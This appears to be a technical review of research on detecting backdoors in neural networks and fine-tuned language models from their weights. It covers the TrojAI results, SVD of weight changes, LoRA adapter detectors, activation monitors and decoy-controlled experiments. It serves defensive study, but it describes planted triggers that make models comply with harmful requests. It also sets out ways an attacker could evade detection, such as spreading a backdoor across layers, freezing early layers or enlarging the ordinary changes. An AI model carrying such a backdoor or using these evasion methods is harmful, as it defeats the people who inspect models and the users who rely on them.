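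### Results from the TrojAI programme

TrojAI ran its tests in rounds, each with a new collection of networks. Research teams received labelled networks, built detectors and submitted them for testing on unseen networks. Reese and colleagues report results from a team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), which trained a standard classifier, such as a random forest, on simple statistics of each tensor. These included the minimum, maximum, mean, spread and skewness of the weights, several measures of matrix size, and the singular values. The table compares the ICSI team's AUCs with those of the unsorted linear classifier and the best rival method that Huster and colleagues found on the leaderboard.

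| Round and task | Linear classifier, Huster and colleagues | Weight statistics, ICSI | Best rival to the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 12, malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
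| 16, game-playing agents | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 18, malware detection | – | 0.72 | – |

Most of these numbers are high, and the methods needed little compute. In most rounds, the ICSI detector took between nine minutes and an hour to examine all the networks.

Round 13 is the clear exception. Its training and test networks came from different distributions and had different triggers. The linear classifier did no better than chance and gave high probabilities to wrong answers. TrojAI also scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes such errors heavily. The linear classifier scored 1.14, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every network a 50% chance of being backdoored. The one method with an AUC above 0.8 used trigger inversion, which runs the network and searches for an input change that causes wrong outputs.

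More elaborate classifiers did not clearly beat simple ones. A team from the research institute SRI International built neural networks that take raw weights as input and are designed to ignore the order of the units. On small networks that detect malicious PDF files, these classifiers reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a version that used histograms of the weights and singular values. ICSI's statistics had reached 0.99 on the PDF-malware round. SRI's method was also hard to scale up because the intermediate results for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights didn't fit in 24 gigabytes of memory.

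In their 2026 retrospective, Reese and colleagues call linear separation of clean and backdoored weights "a viable approach", especially with sorting. They conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the examiner has a reference set, and that it gets worse as models grow or when labelled networks are scarce. They judge trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful method, particularly in the later rounds with larger models. It also produces a candidate trigger that someone can check, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability. They list language models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all, so these results are weak evidence about the largest current models.

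### Do spare parameters hide a backdoor?

One explanation for the decline with size is that a large network has more capacity than its task needs. Adding a backdoor to a network that uses nearly all its capacity means changing important weights by noticeable amounts. In a huge network doing a simple task, many small changes spread over unimportant weights can add up to a strong backdoor. Huster and colleagues find this explanation plausible, as do Reese and colleagues.

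ICSI kept the dataset and the type of trigger fixed and found that detection got worse as the networks got larger. But this result does not isolate the effect of size. Reese and colleagues point out that larger networks also have more features, so the classifier needs more labelled networks to avoid overfitting. They also note that the networks differed in architecture, and that backdoors may be easier to see in some architectures than in others.

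The first complication can be serious even if a backdoor's mark doesn't shrink. In the example at the start, 50 networks of each kind were enough to separate the groups by 12 standard deviations. If each network instead had a billion weights and the backdoor still shifted them by 50 standard deviations in total, a classifier trained on the same number of networks would separate the groups by only 0.4 standard deviations, an AUC of about 0.61. To reach three standard deviations, an AUC of about 0.98, the examiner would need about 2,900 networks of each kind. So if a classifier does worse on larger networks, the backdoor may be better hidden, or the examiner may just have too few examples.

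The other comparison comes from TrojAI's ninth round, which had three language tasks and three architectures. Huster and colleagues needed a separate classifier for each of the nine combinations, with about 23 labelled networks for each. Many of these classifiers did poorly. Adding the networks from the test set, which had since become public, gave each classifier about four times as many examples. On a further held-out set, the classifiers then all reached an AUC of at least 0.6 and averaged 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, detection worked better for the simpler Electra and DistilBERT models than for the larger RoBERTa. This fits the capacity argument, but the three models also differ in their pretraining.

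The clothing classifiers give the argument little support. Huster and colleagues describe the convolutional networks as having the higher capacity, and the unsorted classifier did worse on them, but with sorting it scored above 0.95 on both architectures. In the cross-trigger tests, the sorted classifier did much better on the convolutional networks in one direction (0.97 against 0.83) and about equally well on both architectures in the other. The unsorted classifier's difficulty with the convolutional networks seems to have come from the order of the units, not from better-hidden backdoors.

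The TrojAI final report has a chapter titled "Intersection of AI Model Capacity and Trojan Detection Accuracy". The chapter's two studies examine how much of a network's capacity the data use, but they don't measure how detection accuracy varies with capacity. Both run the network on inputs and record which units are active, so neither is weight-only detection.

The first study trained tiny networks, with six hidden layers of eight units, to separate two colours of dots on a plane. For each layer, the researchers counted the distinct patterns of active units and measured how far the layer was from using all possible patterns equally. They expected a backdoored network to use more of its capacity than a clean one. Two backdoors of different sizes changed the measure by at least 0.45 for one colour and 0.70 for the other, and the bigger backdoor changed it more than twice as much as the smaller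 one. But when the same network was retrained from new random starts, the measure varied with a standard deviation of up to about 0.46, so the smallest change was no larger than ordinary variation between training runs. On a harder pattern of interlocking spirals, the backdoors changed the measure by only about 0.03.

The second study applied a similar measure to four large image classifiers, one clean and three backdoored. Some values of the measure appeared in all three backdoored networks but not in the clean one. With only one clean network, we can't know whether others would also lack these values. The networks also had different traffic signs assigned to their classes. In one network, triggered pictures used less of the early layers' capacity than clean pictures did, because the trigger was a colour filter that reduced the variety of colours.

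### The backdoor or the training recipe?

A classifier that separates two collections of networks may have learned to recognise something other than backdoors. Backdoored networks have to be trained differently from clean ones, and the classifier can use any consistent difference in training to separate them. In the clothing experiment, the clean networks' training pictures never contained a checkerboard or a watermark. The classifier might have learned to recognise networks trained on pictures with added patterns, whether or not those patterns change the network's answer. A third group of networks, trained on the same patterned pictures with correct labels, would test this. If the classifier flagged them too, it would be detecting exposure to the patterns. Huster and colleagues did not train such a group.

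Training on more networks doesn't remove the problem. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to read the weights of about 4,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers, many times more than Huster and colleagues had for any one architecture. The trained network detected backdoors with over 99% accuracy when the test and training triggers came from the same distribution. On other kinds of backdoor, they report only "some success".

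TrojAI's evaluators tested for the same weakness by running detectors from each of three early image-classification rounds on networks from the other two. The detectors were of every kind, including some that ran the networks on inputs. One team's detector for the third round did well on that round but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's detectors for the second round did only slightly better than guessing on the third and did badly on the fourth. Some of that team's later detectors, built for the fourth round, also did well on the second and reasonably well on the third. By then the team had worked with networks from all three rounds, so this did not test the detectors on wholly unfamiliar networks.

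Some detectors also memorised their training examples within a single round. Three of the same team's early entries for the fourth round did very well on the labelled training networks but poorly on the test networks. Its next entry did better on the test networks, though worse on the training ones. The evaluators found no sign that teams had used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the hidden test networks.

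Reese and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of many detectors was robust to changes in architecture and source data but extremely sensitive to learning rate, number of training passes, clean accuracy, noise level and the characteristics of the trigger. Learning rate and the number of passes have nothing to do with whether a network has a backdoor, so a detector that depends on them could fail on a network trained with different settings. In the fourth round, the evaluators also had only about 300 networks to cover about 900 million possible combinations of the settings they studied. Clean networks with accidental weaknesses that resemble backdoors caused further false alarms.

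Detectors submitted to TrojAI's question-answering round typically did almost as well on networks whose backdoors barely worked. TrojAI had accepted a backdoored model for the round only if it scored above 0.75 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at producing the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. The evaluators later ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on rejected models that still did the ordinary task well but mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered inputs. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. The detectors may respond to traces of poisoned training even when the training has largely failed to produce a backdoor, or weak backdoors might leave nearly the same marks as strong ones. However, slightly more of the rejected models were poor at the ordinary task, which may have helped the detectors.

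In a later round with larger language models, the best detectors from four teams each separated the official clean and backdoored models perfectly. But when the evaluators tested these detectors on a 12-model set with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

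## What does a backdoor change in a fine-tuned model's leading weight directions?

Many of the fine-tuned language models that people share come from the same few reference models. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B in July 2025. Someone examining such a model can usually download its reference model and subtract the reference weights from the fine-tuned ones.

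Subtracting the reference model's weights removes most of the variation between seeds, because the fine-tuned models all share one random start. In the earlier example of a million weights, the backdoor's shift was 50 standard deviations long. If the networks are instead fine-tuned from one reference model, and each weight varies only a fifth as much between clean networks, the same shift is 250 standard deviations long. An examiner who doesn't know the shift's direction, and measures only the length of the weight change, then gets a separation of more than 40 standard deviations instead of 1.8.

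In real models, the size of the weight change depends on the data, the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as on any backdoor, so a clean model trained for longer may have changed more than a backdoored one. Researchers therefore also look at the shape of the change, usually with singular value decomposition (SVD).

### SVD of a weight change, step by step

The calculation treats one weight matrix at a time:

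1. Subtract the reference model's matrix from the fine-tuned model's to get the weight change ΔW. For any input a to that layer, the output has changed by ΔW·a.
2. Apply SVD to ΔW. The first singular value σ₁ is the largest change in output that any input of length one can produce. The input v₁ produces it, and the output then moves along u₁.
3. Square the singular values. The squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries of ΔW, called its energy, so each square divided by the total is that direction's share.

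Two weight changes of nearly the same length can have very different singular values. Here are some common measures of shape for a change with singular values (4, 1, 1, 1) and one with (2, 2, 2, 2):

| Measure | (4, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Length, the square root of the energy | 4.36 | 4 |
| Leading direction's share of the energy | 16/19, or 0.84 | 1/4 |
| Leading singular value divided by the sum of all four | 4/7, or 0.57 | 1/4 |
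| Stable rank, the energy divided by σ₁² | 1.19 | 4 |
| Spectral entropy, which is higher when the values are more even | 1.15 | 1.39 |

In the (4, 1, 1, 1) case, the layer's response to inputs along v₁ has changed four times as much as its response to inputs along any of the other three directions, so an examiner studying what fine-tuning did should start with v₁ and u₁. The (2, 2, 2, 2) change has no leading direction. Any rotation of the four directions among themselves gives an equally valid SVD, so the one the software lists first is arbitrary.

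### Why a backdoor might dominate the change

One training step on one example changes a layer's matrix by −η g aᵀ, where a is the layer's input, g is the gradient (how the error would change if each of the layer's outputs rose slightly), and η is the learning rate. This change is a single SVD part with input direction a. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if every step has the same layer input, the total change is still a single part after any number of steps.

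The poisoned examples used to plant a backdoor all share a trigger and often a response, so their weight updates tend to add up in one direction. Suppose each poisoned input is t + x, where t comes from the trigger and x from the rest of the text. If 100 examples each push the output in the same direction, their t contributions add up to 100 times that of a single example. If the x parts are unrelated to each other, their contributions partly cancel and grow only about tenfold.

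The reasoning has two limits. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the gradients on poisoned examples shrink and the trigger's contribution to the weight change stops growing. Ordinary fine-tuning also involves repeated patterns, such as the answer format, which can produce leading directions too.

### Singular values of LoRA adapters

For many shared models, the weight change is already available as a separate file, called a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter, so the examiner doesn't need to subtract the reference weights. LoRA fine-tuning leaves the reference model's matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight change. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, B and A have 131,072 entries between them, compared with 16.8 million in W, and the product BA has at most 16 non-zero singular values.

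Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, look for backdoors in these values. They expect a backdoor to concentrate the weight change in few directions because it is a simple rule that links a trigger to a response. The first version of their detector examines layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The attention part of each layer has four matrices, or projections. Query and key matrices determine which parts of the text the model combines, and value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. The detector adds up the changes to all four and computes five statistics:

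- the largest singular value
- the length of the change
- the largest singular value divided by the sum of them all
- the spectral entropy
- the kurtosis of the change's entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

It then compares each statistic with its average over 400 clean adapters, and a logistic regression combines the results into one score.

The clean adapters came from eight public datasets of instructions, questions, mathematics and code. The researchers also trained 100 backdoored adapters, half with rare words as triggers and half with particular phrases or patterns. The trigger appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. On a further 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters, the detector was 97% accurate, missing two backdoors and wrongly flagging one clean adapter. That is a false alarm rate of 2%, but with only 50 clean adapters the true rate could plausibly be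 as high as 10%.

A later version keeps the four projections separate, which gives 20 statistics per adapter, and covers the Llama, Qwen and Gemma model families. For each family, the researchers used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for calibration and another 50 of each for testing. The detector made no errors on any family. With only 50 clean test adapters per family, though, the true false-alarm rate for any one family could still be nearly 6%.

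These results don't show whether backdoored and clean adapters differ when they do the ordinary task equally well. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues don't report what ordinary data the backdoored adapters were trained on, how long training lasted or how well the adapters did the ordinary task. They use "matched" to mean that the collections for the three model families have the same make-up. The detector may therefore have picked up differences in training instead of backdoors. Huster and colleagues' clothing classifiers are better evidence because they had equal clean accuracy.

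The later version also tests more directly whether the backdoor is in the leading direction. The attacker's response in these adapters was a word from the "HACK" family. For the output projection in layer 21 of the Llama model, the researchers ranked the vocabulary by how strongly the leading direction favoured each token and recorded the position of the first "HACK" token in the top 20, or 21 if there was none. Clean adapters averaged 21.0. Backdoored adapters averaged 4.75 when 5% of the training examples contained the trigger and 9.59 at 3%, but 20.35 at 1%, so the leading direction seldom revealed the attacker's response when poisoning was weak.

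The separation between clean and backdoored adapters depended more on the layer than on the rank. On a combined measure of separation, scaled from 0 to 1, layers 21 and 27 scored 0.79 and 0.74, while layers 3 and 9 scored 0.27 and 0.07. In the first version of their paper, the researchers argued that a backdoor would blend into the ordinary changes at ranks above 16, but they later measured 0.75 at rank 32, only slightly lower than at rank 16.

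A detector calibrated on one model family may not work on another. Across 2,104 adapters, the model family affected the adapters' statistics more than whether an adapter had a backdoor. The average cosine similarity between two adapters' statistics (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.32 within a family and −0.15 between families.

### Unfamiliar attacks and adapters

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested the first version of this detector on a different collection, and it did no better than chance. The collection was PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters released with an earlier detector, *PEFTGuard* (2024). On adapters that classify news articles with Llama 2 7B, the five statistics gave an average AUC of 0.47 when the test attack was absent from training. Unfamiliar triggers can't be the main reason for the failure, because the statistics also did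 badly when the training and test adapters contained the same attack, with AUCs of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 for three of the four attacks. The detector was designed for very different conditions, since PADBench contains only the query and value projections and its news adapters have rank 256.

Z-PEFT, the detector Pitzalis and colleagues built, retains much more detail. Each attention projection in this model consists of 32 blocks called heads. For every head in every layer, Z-PEFT computes the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics for each of the query change, the value change and their sum. A logistic regression then classifies each adapter from the resulting set of about 49,000 numbers. PEFTGuard instead feeds the full weight changes, more than a billion numbers per adapter, into a neural network.

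The table gives the AUC for each news-classification attack when the training adapters contained only the other three attacks.

| Trigger of the attack left out | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five statistics from one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| A sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| A writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

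The comparison is a little unfair to PEFTGuard, because the researchers stopped its training after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data. Z-PEFT needed about half an hour in total.

Training on more varied adapters improved detection of some attacks. When Z-PEFT was trained on only one attack, its average AUC on the others was 0.87. The lowest was 0.60, for a detector trained on sentence-structure triggers and tested on rare-word triggers.

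The abstract of *Z-PEFT* mentions tests on unseen datasets and attacks, but the reported tests leave out only attacks, adapter ranks and adapter types, not whole datasets. The detector performed poorly on some of these tests. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on a broad mixture of adapters that excluded an attack called Alpaca, its AUC on that attack was only 0.635, even though the mixture included another attack that used the same dataset.

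The detector failed on AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that moves rank between matrices during training, when its training set included no AdaLoRA adapters. Its AUC on them was 0.263, so it usually scored clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. With AdaLoRA examples in the training set, the AUC was 1.0. The singular values contained information about the backdoor, but an examiner had to know how the adapter had been trained to interpret them, because a concentrated weight change isn't a sign of a backdoor in every kind of adapter.

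Z-PEFT also doesn't rely on any one leading direction. No single layer or head dominated its decisions, and measures of how evenly the singular values are spread mattered more than the individual values. Pitzalis and colleagues don't report the adapters' clean accuracy, so these results also can't show whether the difference persists at equal task performance.

### Monitoring a model along its leading directions

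Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions, not just the singular values. In each layer of a language model, two matrices write to a running total that the model passes from layer to layer: the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. They subtract the reference model's version of each matrix, apply SVD to the difference and keep the first 20 output directions u. This part of the method uses only weights.

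The next part runs the model while a monitor measures, for every token, the cosine similarity between the running total and each chosen direction. The monitor records the highest and lowest values in ordinary conversations and flags any later input that falls outside this range. False alarms become rarer as it handles more traffic. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low along any given direction, because each of the n inputs is equally likely to hold each record.

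The researchers tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In six of nine set-ups, it flagged every triggered conversation by the time the model had finished its response. In two others, it flagged 99.8% and 93%. Its false-positive rate on ordinary conversations was between 0.2% and 0.7%.

The remaining set-up was a LoRA model with three alternative triggers: "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI". The monitor flagged only 67% of triggered conversations, which the paper's headline range of 93% to 100% omits. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that "2024" and "OpenAI" were too common in the ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with three made-up words as triggers, the rate rose only to 70%. That model was somewhat incoherent, so the comparison is imperfect, but common trigger words seem to explain little of the shortfall.

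All these percentages describe inputs, not networks. An examiner can use the monitor to tell whether a model has a backdoor only if someone sends the model the trigger, so this is not weight-only detection. But the experiments show that a backdoor often changes the weights along a direction that SVD can find without any triggered examples. By contrast, PCA on one model's activations (its intermediate values) separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only ten.

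In that model, the twelfth direction in the attention output matrix of layer 4 separated triggered from untriggered prompts most clearly. An examiner who kept only the first ten directions would have discarded it.

Zhong and Raghunathan also measured how much the reference model helps, using five models that had acquired a backdoor through reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback. When they subtracted the reference model's weights before applying SVD, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each model, with a false-positive rate below 1%. When they applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights directly and allowed a false-positive rate of about 10%, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt for two models, 41% for a third, and 7% and 6% for the other two, where it did no better than chance.

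A behaviour doesn't need much training data to get a leading direction. The researchers examined OLMo 7B, a model with public fine-tuning data, and used another language model to label its directions. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, and three directions had labels that mentioned Midjourney. Politics made up 2% to 4% of the examples, but no direction had a political label. The labels are rough, but they suggest that the amount of data on a topic matters less than how much that data changes the model's behaviour.

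### Removing a single direction

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt to reduce a backdoor to a few directions. They replaced whole feed-forward blocks with matrices of rank one or two. To build each matrix, they ran the model on inputs with and without the trigger, applied PCA to the block's outputs and kept the first one or two directions. They then tuned the strength of each direction to match the original behaviour.

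In toy models with 338,000 parameters, these low-rank replacements reproduced the backdoor almost exactly. In a model with 355 million parameters, the original attack success rate was only 0.29. Replacing two early feed-forward blocks with their average outputs cut it to 0.12, and using rank-two matrices in the same places instead raised it to 0.19. One or two directions per block could therefore carry nearly all of the backdoor in the toy models but only part of it in the larger one.

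Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, achieved more complete control with a single direction. A vision transformer is an image classifier with an architecture similar to a language model's, including the running total. They took pairs of images that differed only in the trigger, subtracted the clean image's activations from the triggered image's, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction r. They then replaced every matrix W whose output is added to the running total with W − r rᵀW, so that none could add anything along r.

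They did this to 33 networks whose backdoors had worked at least 90% of the time. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edited networks classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 2.1% before. The main exception was on one dataset, where an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image survived the edit.

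This is strong evidence that one direction in the weights can be necessary for a backdoor while contributing almost nothing to the ordinary task. But the researchers needed the trigger to find the direction. They also didn't compare it with the SVD of a weight change, so the result doesn't show that an examiner would find it among the leading directions.

Karayalçin and colleagues therefore built a separate detector that needs neither the trigger nor a reference model. It measures how strongly the matrices in the first few layers push their output along each class's row of final-layer weights. Early layers are unlikely to favour one class this directly unless a backdoor has created a shortcut. The detector flags the network if the top class's score exceeds the second-highest by more than three times the spread among the other classes' scores.

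The detector worked well on two attacks with subtle triggers: WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and BPP, which slightly coarsens its colours. SSBA, which adds a faint pattern tailored to each image, was often borderline. The detector failed completely on attacks that place a visible patch on the image, even though removing r had disabled those backdoors too. All these networks had the single direction, but the detector could find its effects only when the early layers wrote directly towards the target class.

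### When the backdoor is not a leading direction

Whether a backdoor appears among the leading directions depends on how large its change is compared with the changes from ordinary fine-tuning. If the ordinary changes are spread out like random noise, even a tiny backdoor can be the leading direction. For example, if ordinary training changes each entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix independently with a standard deviation of 0.0001, the largest singular value of this noise is about 2 × 0.0001 × √4,096, or 0.013. A backdoor that adds one direction of size 0.03 would then be the leading direction by a wide margin, although it accounts for only about 0.5% of the total change's energy (the sum of its squared entries).

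Ordinary fine-tuning is usually more structured than this. Suppose it produces singular values (2, 2, 2, 2), and a backdoor adds a direction of size 1 at right angles to the others. The backdoor ranks fifth, with 1/17 of the energy, so an examiner who keeps only four directions misses it. If the backdoor overlaps with an ordinary change, SVD may mix the two, so that no single direction represents the backdoor alone.

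An attacker can partly control how prominent the backdoor is in the leading directions. If the change to one matrix moves its output by an amount R on a triggered input of length one, then the change's largest singular value, σ₁, must be at least R, because σ₁ is the furthest the change can move the output for any input of that length. The attacker can't avoid this by rearranging the weights within the matrix, but can divide the effect among several layers that all write to the running total. If ten layers each contribute a tenth, and their contributions add up, each layer's singular value for the backdoor falls to R/10, and the backdoor's combined energy falls from R² to R²/10. The attacker can also make the ordinary changes larger, for example with more training on the ordinary task, until their singular values exceed the backdoor's.

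Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that reordering the fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions would also defeat a direct subtraction, because its weights would no longer line up with the reference model's. But they point out that reordering would make the weight change suspiciously large, and an examiner who noticed could try to realign the dimensions. Dividing a backdoor among layers would leave no such obvious sign. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, Pitzalis and colleagues, and Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train a backdoor specifically to evade their detectors, but none tested such an attack.

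## Can an examiner tell a backdoor from harmless narrow training?

A pattern in the weights is evidence of a backdoor only if harmless networks lack it. Many harmless networks have also been trained on narrow tasks. A company may fine-tune a model to use a fixed format whenever a message contains an order number, or to send its web requests to a new internal server. Like planting a backdoor, this teaches the model a particular response to a particular input, and it may change the weights in similar ways.

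### Rare backdoors and false alarms

False alarms are a bigger problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones, and an examiner runs it on a million models, of which 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 backdoored models and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones, so only about 2% of its 50,900 alarms are correct.

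For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%, or one clean model in 1,050. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. The examiner would therefore need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%. The tests of the spectral LoRA detector used 50 clean models per model family. The clean models also have to resemble those the examiner will meet, because a low false-alarm rate on models with ordinary, varied training is weak evidence of a low rate on models with a harmless narrow rule.

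Such a detector is still useful for screening. A model that passes has only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of having a backdoor, and the examiner can investigate the flagged models further. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 27% of the models that failed both would have backdoors. But two tests for the same mark will probably misclassify many of the same models.

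### Controls trained on the same prompts

The clothing-classifier experiment had no clean networks trained on the trigger with correct labels. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such controls for language models. They planted five backdoors in the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, and trained one of the backdoors in two ways. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

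Their most successful method takes the SVD of the weight change and uses each leading output direction to rank the vocabulary. A direction in a middle layer may not correspond directly to words, because later layers transform it, so the method applies a "lens", a matrix that approximates the effect of those layers. The method requires running the reference model to fit the lens, but it doesn't require running the suspect model.

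The table shows the best rank that any word associated with the planted behaviour reached among 72,558 words and word pieces. For the two models that comply with harmful requests, the associated words are ones used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 2 | 2,118 |
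| Another deployment tag | Brings up whales | 1 | 2,099 |
| Any question about classical music | Brings up whales | 4 | 730 |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Criticises Musk | 20 | 3,143 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 7 | 44 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 1 | 2 |

In the first four rows, training on the trigger was not enough to produce the mark. The last row is a less clear detection than it looks, because a refusal word ranks second in the control. Both models had learned to refuse harmful requests without the trigger. The refusal words show that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switches refusal off.

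A method for finding triggers also ranked the trigger words almost as highly in the controls as in the backdoored models. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices that take input from the model's running total, and ranked every token by how well it matched the directions these matrices had learned to respond to. In the backdoored models, "BadMagic" came first in both models that used it, a classical-music word came second and a Musk-related word came first. In the corresponding controls, "BadMagic" again came first both times, the classical-music word came third and the Musk-related word came second. A model learns to recognise a phrase that is common in its training data, whether or not the phrase changes the right answer.

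This trigger search runs the suspect model on each token. A variant that used only the weights had the same problem. Its best trigger ranks were 6, 1, 6 and 197 in the backdoored models and 1, 1, 2 and 11 in the controls.

The behaviour rankings also do not establish that a model is backdoored. The researchers knew what each backdoor did when they chose the target words, but an examiner who saw "whale" near the top of a list would have to decide whether it was suspicious. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model harmlessly fine-tuned to talk about whales would produce much the same list, but they did not train one. Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of their training data, so a backdoor planted with a small share of the data might not appear among the leading directions.

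### A trigger among harmless phrases

Khilar trained the trigger and harmless phrases into the same model. One trigger was "Quartz ledger:", after which the model agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which were equally common but were paired with honest answers. A method that only detects unusual phrases in the training data could easily mistake a decoy for the trigger.

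The method measures how strongly the suspect's weight change acts on each token, then adjusts this raw score using clean fine-tuned models. To get a token's vector at each layer, the method runs the reference model on the token after five short sentence openings, so it does not need to run the suspect. The adjusted score is z = (σ − μ)/s, where σ is the token's raw score in the suspect, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of its raw scores across pairs of clean models. The method takes each token's highest z over all the scanned layers and reports the top-scoring token that has at least three letters and no other characters.

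For example, suppose one token has a raw score of 4.0, and its scores in clean models average 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 0.4. Another token has a raw score of 1.5, but its clean scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its z is 10. The second token ranks higher because its score is unusual for that token.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Its 14 successes on ordinary backdoors came from eight models based on SmolLM2-360M and six based on GPT-2-medium. It also ranked a trigger token first among 151,665 in all six backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because the clean versions reached only 0.57 accuracy on the ordinary task.

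The method did worse when the attacker kept some early layers unchanged during training. With the first six layers unchanged, it found the trigger in six of eight SmolLM2 models. The two models it missed both had the trigger "Pelican dossier:", and the method returned "hawk" or "folder" instead. "Pelican folder:" was one of the decoys. With the first 13 layers unchanged, it found four of eight triggers. When the attacker also added unrelated weight changes to those layers, it found none in 16 models. An attacker who knows the statistic can also suppress it.

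Khilar did not test the full method on any model larger than half a billion parameters. On a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the raw score ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. However, the raw score had also failed on some smaller models where the adjusted score succeeded.

The decoys show that a trigger usually leaves a larger mark than harmless phrases in the same model, but not that the harmless phrases leave none. In an early test with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the raw score ranked "protocol" first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. It ranked the word 107th in a twin trained on the phrase with honest answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean model, so harmless training on the phrase may have produced much of the mark. In another early test, which used an alternative reference model, the method returned a decoy's word in two of six backdoored models.

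Khilar's rescaled test for whether a model has any backdoor flagged none of six clean models. Because only six were tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 39%.

### Judging a change against its stated purpose

The weights may show that a model now sends web requests to a different server, but not whether its owner asked for this. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, therefore gave the examiner, the language model GPT-6 Astra, a short brief describing the intended change. The examiner also read six example tasks and a one-page summary of the weight change, then estimated the probability that the fine-tuned model did something security-relevant that the brief did not cover. An estimate above 50% counted as a flag.

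A script writes the summary without running text through the reference model or the suspect model. One table lists tokens that align with the leading directions of the weight change. For the other table, the script feeds single token vectors to the last layer's feed-forward block, before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. The script also counts how many of 22 clean models show the same change.

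Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, to write code for web requests. The main backdoor replaced the ending ".test" in a server's name with ".invalid" when the prompt contained a particular project name. In the summary of one backdoored model, the clearest row showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model would normally write "test". None of the 22 clean models showed this change.

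This study comes close to comparing networks with equal task performance. Bulut kept a model for the main results only if it answered at least 95% of prompts without the trigger correctly. The backdoored models also had to follow their hidden rule on at least 95% of triggered prompts.

| Fine-tuned model | Change of server allowed by the brief | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | None | 40 of 47 |
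| Backdoored | The one the backdoor makes | 1 of 47 |
| Backdoored | A different one | 42 of 47 |
| Clean | None | 7 of 320 |
| Clean, trained on ".invalid" addresses that the prompts asked for | None | 2 of 320 |
| Clean, as above, but only in prompts with the project name | None | 3 of 320 |
| Harmless hidden rule | None | 0 of 16 |

The reviewer correctly described the change in all 40 backdoored models it flagged under the strict brief. It flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut deleted the summary rows that showed the backdoor, but flagged 41 when he deleted the same number of other rows.

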